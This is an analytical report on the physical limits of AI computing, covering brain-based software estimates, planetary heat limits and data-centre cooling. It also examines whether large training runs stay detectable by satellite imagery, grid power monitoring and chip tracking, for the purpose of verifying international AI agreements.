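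The software estimate rests on weaker evidence. Forethought started from an estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. It assumed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹ operations, based on an increase from GPT-4 equal to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude, since the brain shows that such learning is possible. Forethought then added four to ten orders of magnitude, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning algorithm. The total range is therefore 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

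The brain is a working example of only the first five orders of magnitude, and even those depend on uncertain estimates of how many operations a brain performs. Taken literally, a gain of 10¹² would reduce a training run of 10²⁹ operations to 10¹⁷, which an H100 could finish in two minutes, and that is hard to believe. But many improvements in algorithms may help only at large scale, in which case the gain would make large runs more capable without making today's models so cheap to reproduce. Even a small part of the gain would weaken the effect of an efficiency limit more than any plausible change in the price of electricity.

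Heat sets a separate limit on total computation. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the planet's capacity to shed heat will become the main bottleneck in the coming decades. Earth sheds heat only by radiating it into space. Solar and wind power redirect energy that would have become heat anyway, while fossil and nuclear power add heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in fuel.

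Earth's energy balance gives a rough idea of the size of this limit. The planet absorbs about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so

$$\frac{\Delta T}{T} \approx \frac{1}{4}\,\frac{\Delta P}{P}.$$

Earth radiates heat at a temperature of about 255 K. Adding 1% to the heat it must radiate would raise that temperature by 0.6 K, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour would increase the warming at the surface. That 1% is 1.2×10¹⁵ watts, or 60 times the world's current energy use. If fossil and nuclear fuels supplied the growth in energy use and the world accepted no more warming than this, total use could rise only about 60-fold, rather than 3,000-fold. Forethought's estimate of five orders of magnitude on Earth would fall to just under four.

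Solar power avoids most of this problem, but covering deserts with dark panels would still warm the planet somewhat, because the panels absorb light that pale ground would have reflected.

Zhu and Zhu think AI could offset some of its own heat by making the rest of the economy less wasteful, for instance by choosing better routes for ships. They expect the Jevons paradox to reduce these savings, because people would use the saved energy to expand production and computing. Their warning that added heat could tip the planet into sudden ecological collapse is more speculative than the energy balance.

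The heat limit allows a very large number of operations. At the CMOS limit for 16 bits, 1.2×10¹⁵ watts would support 3.5×10²⁹ operations a second, enough for 3,500 runs of 10²⁶ operations every second. Computation could still be scarce, in that people would pay for more of it, but the scarcity would not make a run of today's size unaffordable to anyone.

Moving computers into space would keep their heat away from Earth, though each launch releases some heat. In a vacuum, the machines can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at 300 K emits at most 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs more than two square kilometres of radiating surface. Hotter radiators can be smaller, since a surface can radiate 16 times as much when its absolute temperature doubles. But the minimum energy for erasing a bit or resisting thermal noise rises with the temperature of the chips.

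## Whether large computations would stay visible

A data centre has nowhere to store the energy it uses, so the power it draws has to leave as heat almost immediately. A site that performs R operations a second on chips with a peak efficiency of η gives off heat at a rate of

$$P = \kappa\,\frac{R}{\eta},$$

where κ allows for cooling, other equipment and the time that the arithmetic units spend waiting. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate a real run's electricity, κ is about six. An observer who can measure P and knows which chips are inside can therefore estimate R. More efficient chips make the same computation harder to notice.

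### Getting rid of the heat

Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules. To remove 100 MW by evaporation alone, a site has to evaporate

$$\frac{10^8\ \text{J/s}}{2.4\times10^6\ \text{J/kg}} \approx 42\ \text{kg/s} \approx 3{,}600\ \text{tonnes a day},$$

or nearly one and a half Olympic swimming pools. Removing the same heat with air that warms by 10 degrees would take about 10 tonnes of air a second, which is over 8,000 cubic metres.

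*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that a 10 MW data centre fits in about 2,000 square metres. That is 5,000 watts per square metre of ground, and a surface at 300 K radiates at most 460 watts per square metre, so the building's surface can't get rid of this much heat.

Operators therefore need large cooling machines outdoors. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the two common kinds. In one, water carries the heat to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. The other, an air-cooled chiller, works like a refrigerator and saves water by blowing outside air over its coils. Fans and air conditioners are often enough for ordinary data centres, but a rack of AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack.

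### Estimating a site's power from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts recognise AI data centres in satellite images. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then count the cooling units, measure the fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. The power of the computers, or IT power, is

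$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}.$$

The whole site draws perhaps 1.2 to 1.4 times as much at its peak. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for the building, and the water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 MW.

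Most estimates are less accurate. Based on the specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's value. Epoch AI's estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values it had, but it had tuned the model on the same data. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was implausible for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

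The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a wider range for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's cooling calculations put its capacity at 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure is 300 MW. Comparing a substation with a neighbouring one of about the same size and a known capacity of 150 MW gave a closer estimate, and the local utility later said it would supply another 150 MW. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so this isn't a fully independent test of the method.

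Analysts can estimate how much power a site could use from its cooling equipment, but they need other evidence that the site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, covers a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI looked for parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers, and the coloured traces that spinning fans leave in satellite images. It estimates that the site's IT power rose from 42 MW in June 2025 to 170 MW in August 2026, and projects 351 MW for early 2028.

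Epoch AI puts Horinger's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its 8-bit speed. This figure is less certain than the estimate of the site's power use, because it also depends on which Huawei chips are inside. If both estimates are right, the site uses about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1,450 watts for an actual H100, including its share of the servers and network. A developer without access to the most efficient chips therefore needs a more conspicuous site to do the same computation.

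Thermal images can provide more direct evidence of activity. SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-metre-resolution satellite image of a large bitcoin mine in Texas, in which warm chillers and transformers stand out from idle ones. SynMax flew a thermal camera over a 50 MW data centre unit with a reported startup date of October 2025 and found its cooling equipment cold. Both companies sell such surveys, and neither estimated power use from the heat in its images.

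Electricity records show energy use directly. Caixin Global (2026), citing the local statistics bureau, reports that internet data services in the Chinese city of Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026. That is an average of about 920 MW. A city total doesn't show where any particular site is, but if it is accurate, it puts an upper limit on how much computing the city's data centres can be doing.

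### The smallest site an observer could find

Measuring a known data centre is easier than finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and its methods are meant for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Epoch AI discovers many sites through news reports and company announcements. The 96 sites it covers have a combined IT power of 15.1 GW, and it estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30 to 79%). It warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW.

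Koopmanschap and Barten put the minimum for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a test in which a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Cooling equipment helps explain a limit of about this size. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and smaller sites use the same kinds of cooling equipment as many other commercial buildings.

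Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected. Finding a site also doesn't establish its purpose. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

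A government with reliable data from its own grid could find much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the smallest detectable site at about 25 kW, which is roughly the draw of 16 H100s with their servers and cooling, or of about 20 average American households. About 16% of American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, but most businesses use much less power at night, whereas AI training runs around the clock. Among measured buildings that averaged over 50 kW, only 0.8% typically had an average load above 90% of their monthly peak.

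Utilities have already found loads of this size. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amounts on customers' meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kW. The utility cut annual theft by more than 80% but did not eliminate it. Collecting such data raises privacy concerns.

Foreign governments would usually have less detailed data. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list energy monitoring among the methods a country can use without another's consent, but warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The 10 MW limit is therefore more relevant to an outside observer, while 25 kW is closer to the best case for a government monitoring its own territory.

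### When a run drops below these sizes

A run of N operations that lasts for a time t falls below a minimum detectable power P_min once the chips' peak efficiency exceeds

$$\eta = \frac{\kappa N}{P_{\min}\,t}.$$

The table gives this efficiency for a 100-day run at a single site, with κ = 6.

| Operations | Below 100 MW (FLOP/J) | Below 10 MW (FLOP/J) | Below 25 kW (FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 7×10¹¹ | 7×10¹² | 2.8×10¹⁵ |
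| 10²⁸ | 7×10¹³ | 7×10¹⁴ | 2.8×10¹⁷ |
| 10³⁰ | 7×10¹⁵ | 7×10¹⁶ | 2.8×10¹⁹ |

A run of 10²⁶ operations would draw about 49 MW on H100s at 16 bits but only about 7 MW on Rubin at 8 bits, which is already below the satellite limit. To fall below 25 kW, the threshold for detection with good grid data, the run would need chips ten times more efficient than Ho and colleagues' CMOS limit for 16-bit operations. That efficiency is still within their 4-bit limit of 4.7×10¹⁵, so a government with good grid data could detect a run of this size until 4-bit chips came close to that limit.

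A run of 10²⁸ operations could eventually draw less than 10 MW on CMOS chips at 8-bit precision, but not at 16-bit. Reaching that level would take about 13 years if Rubin's 8-bit efficiency improved by 40% a year. On the more cautious estimate of CMOS's limit, 5×10¹⁴ FP4 operations per joule, the run would still draw about 14 MW at that limit.

A run of 10³⁰ operations would draw well over 10 MW on any CMOS chip that these estimates allow, and about 150 MW even at the 4-bit limit. Chips would need roughly the efficiency that Forethought derived from the Landauer limit to bring the run below 25 kW.

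The results depend on how well the site uses its power. NVIDIA's figures for its planned Rubin site imply that κ could fall to about 1.4, which would lower every efficiency in the table by a factor of about four.

They also depend on time, since doubling the length of a run halves its power. But a developer who takes too long will be overtaken by someone who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. Parshall uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

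$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I},$$

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At present rates, T is about four and a half months. If an international agreement slowed all three, it could rise to about two years. Even over two years, a run of 10²⁷ operations on H100s would need an average of about 32 MW.

### The largest run and the fixed capability

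The largest runs can stay visible even as chips become more efficient, because developers have used the gains to compute more. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These rates equal annual growth of 2.3-fold in power and 3.3-fold in computing capacity, which implies an efficiency gain of about 43% a year, close to the trend for AI chips. Epoch AI often calculates a site's computing capacity from its power, so the match doesn't independently confirm that trend.

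If efficiency stopped improving and computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, power would have to grow just as fast. A physical limit on efficiency would then make the largest sites more visible, until money or electricity ran short. A 1 GW site draws 100 times the satellite limit, however efficient its chips are.

Building such a site also takes many people. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. Epoch AI argues that comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project is misleading, because an AI project of this kind would be much harder to keep secret.

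Koopmanschap and Barten are more concerned about computations that reach a fixed level of capability. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an AI agreement to fail, because better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a dangerous model and better chips allow a smaller site to perform them. Spreading a computation over many sites also weakens the signal at each one.

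The power needed to train a model of a given capability could fall quickly. Parshall assumes that algorithms are now improving threefold a year. Combined with a 40% yearly gain in chip efficiency, this would reduce the power needed 4.2-fold a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today needs about 7 MW on Rubin. An equally capable one would need less than 25 kW in about four years, or in about five if chips stopped improving now. Algorithms may not keep improving this fast, but as long as they do, a limit on chip efficiency would delay the decline only slightly.

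The two arguments are compatible because one is about the largest run at any given time and the other is about a fixed capability. Visible power use is good evidence of who is working at the frontier, but it offers much weaker protection against a model that was dangerous at the frontier several years ago and has since become easy to train.

### From heat to hardware

Most plans for verifying AI agreements already rely on more than heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers computations that use thousands of chips for months and proposes six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. It treats satellite images as a less robust supplement.

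Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of trying to find data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which six include satellite surveillance and six include tracking chip production. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues (2025), includes both, along with power monitoring and inspections of chip factories.

Chips are easier to track where they are made because so few companies are involved. Apart from TSMC, these include the only three makers of high-bandwidth memory and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing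 how many chips a factory has made is not enough to locate them, since smugglers have taken some to China.

Reversible machines would make this evidence much more important, because they reduce heat by switching slowly and therefore need more hardware. About 14,000 conventional chips at 700 W each draw 10 MW. Based on Frank and Edwards's model of the transistors of 2037, it would take about 410,000 adiabatic dies to match the conventional chips' output, and they would draw only about 4 kW. That is below both the satellite limit and Parshall's grid limit, but somebody would have to manufacture almost 30 times as many chips.

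Power meters inside a declared data centre would also become less useful, because the site could do a lot of computation while using little power. Inspectors would have to count the chips and find out how they worked.

When conventional chips become faster at the same power, however, a given run needs less hardware instead of more and releases less heat, so inspectors have to account for much smaller numbers of chips.

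Chip factories would be harder to hide than the chips. Scher and Thiergart think it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten agree about today's frontier chips, but expect that simpler factories will suffice as dangerous models come to need less computation. They think even those factories would be easier to find than the data centres that used their chips.

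Reversible chips might not have to come from the few factories that make today's leading AI chips. Vaire built Ice River with a 22 nm process, and many more factories can make chips of that generation. But the savings in Frank and Edwards's model depend on the far more advanced transistors of 2037, so a reversible machine made in an older factory would need more silicon, more power or both.
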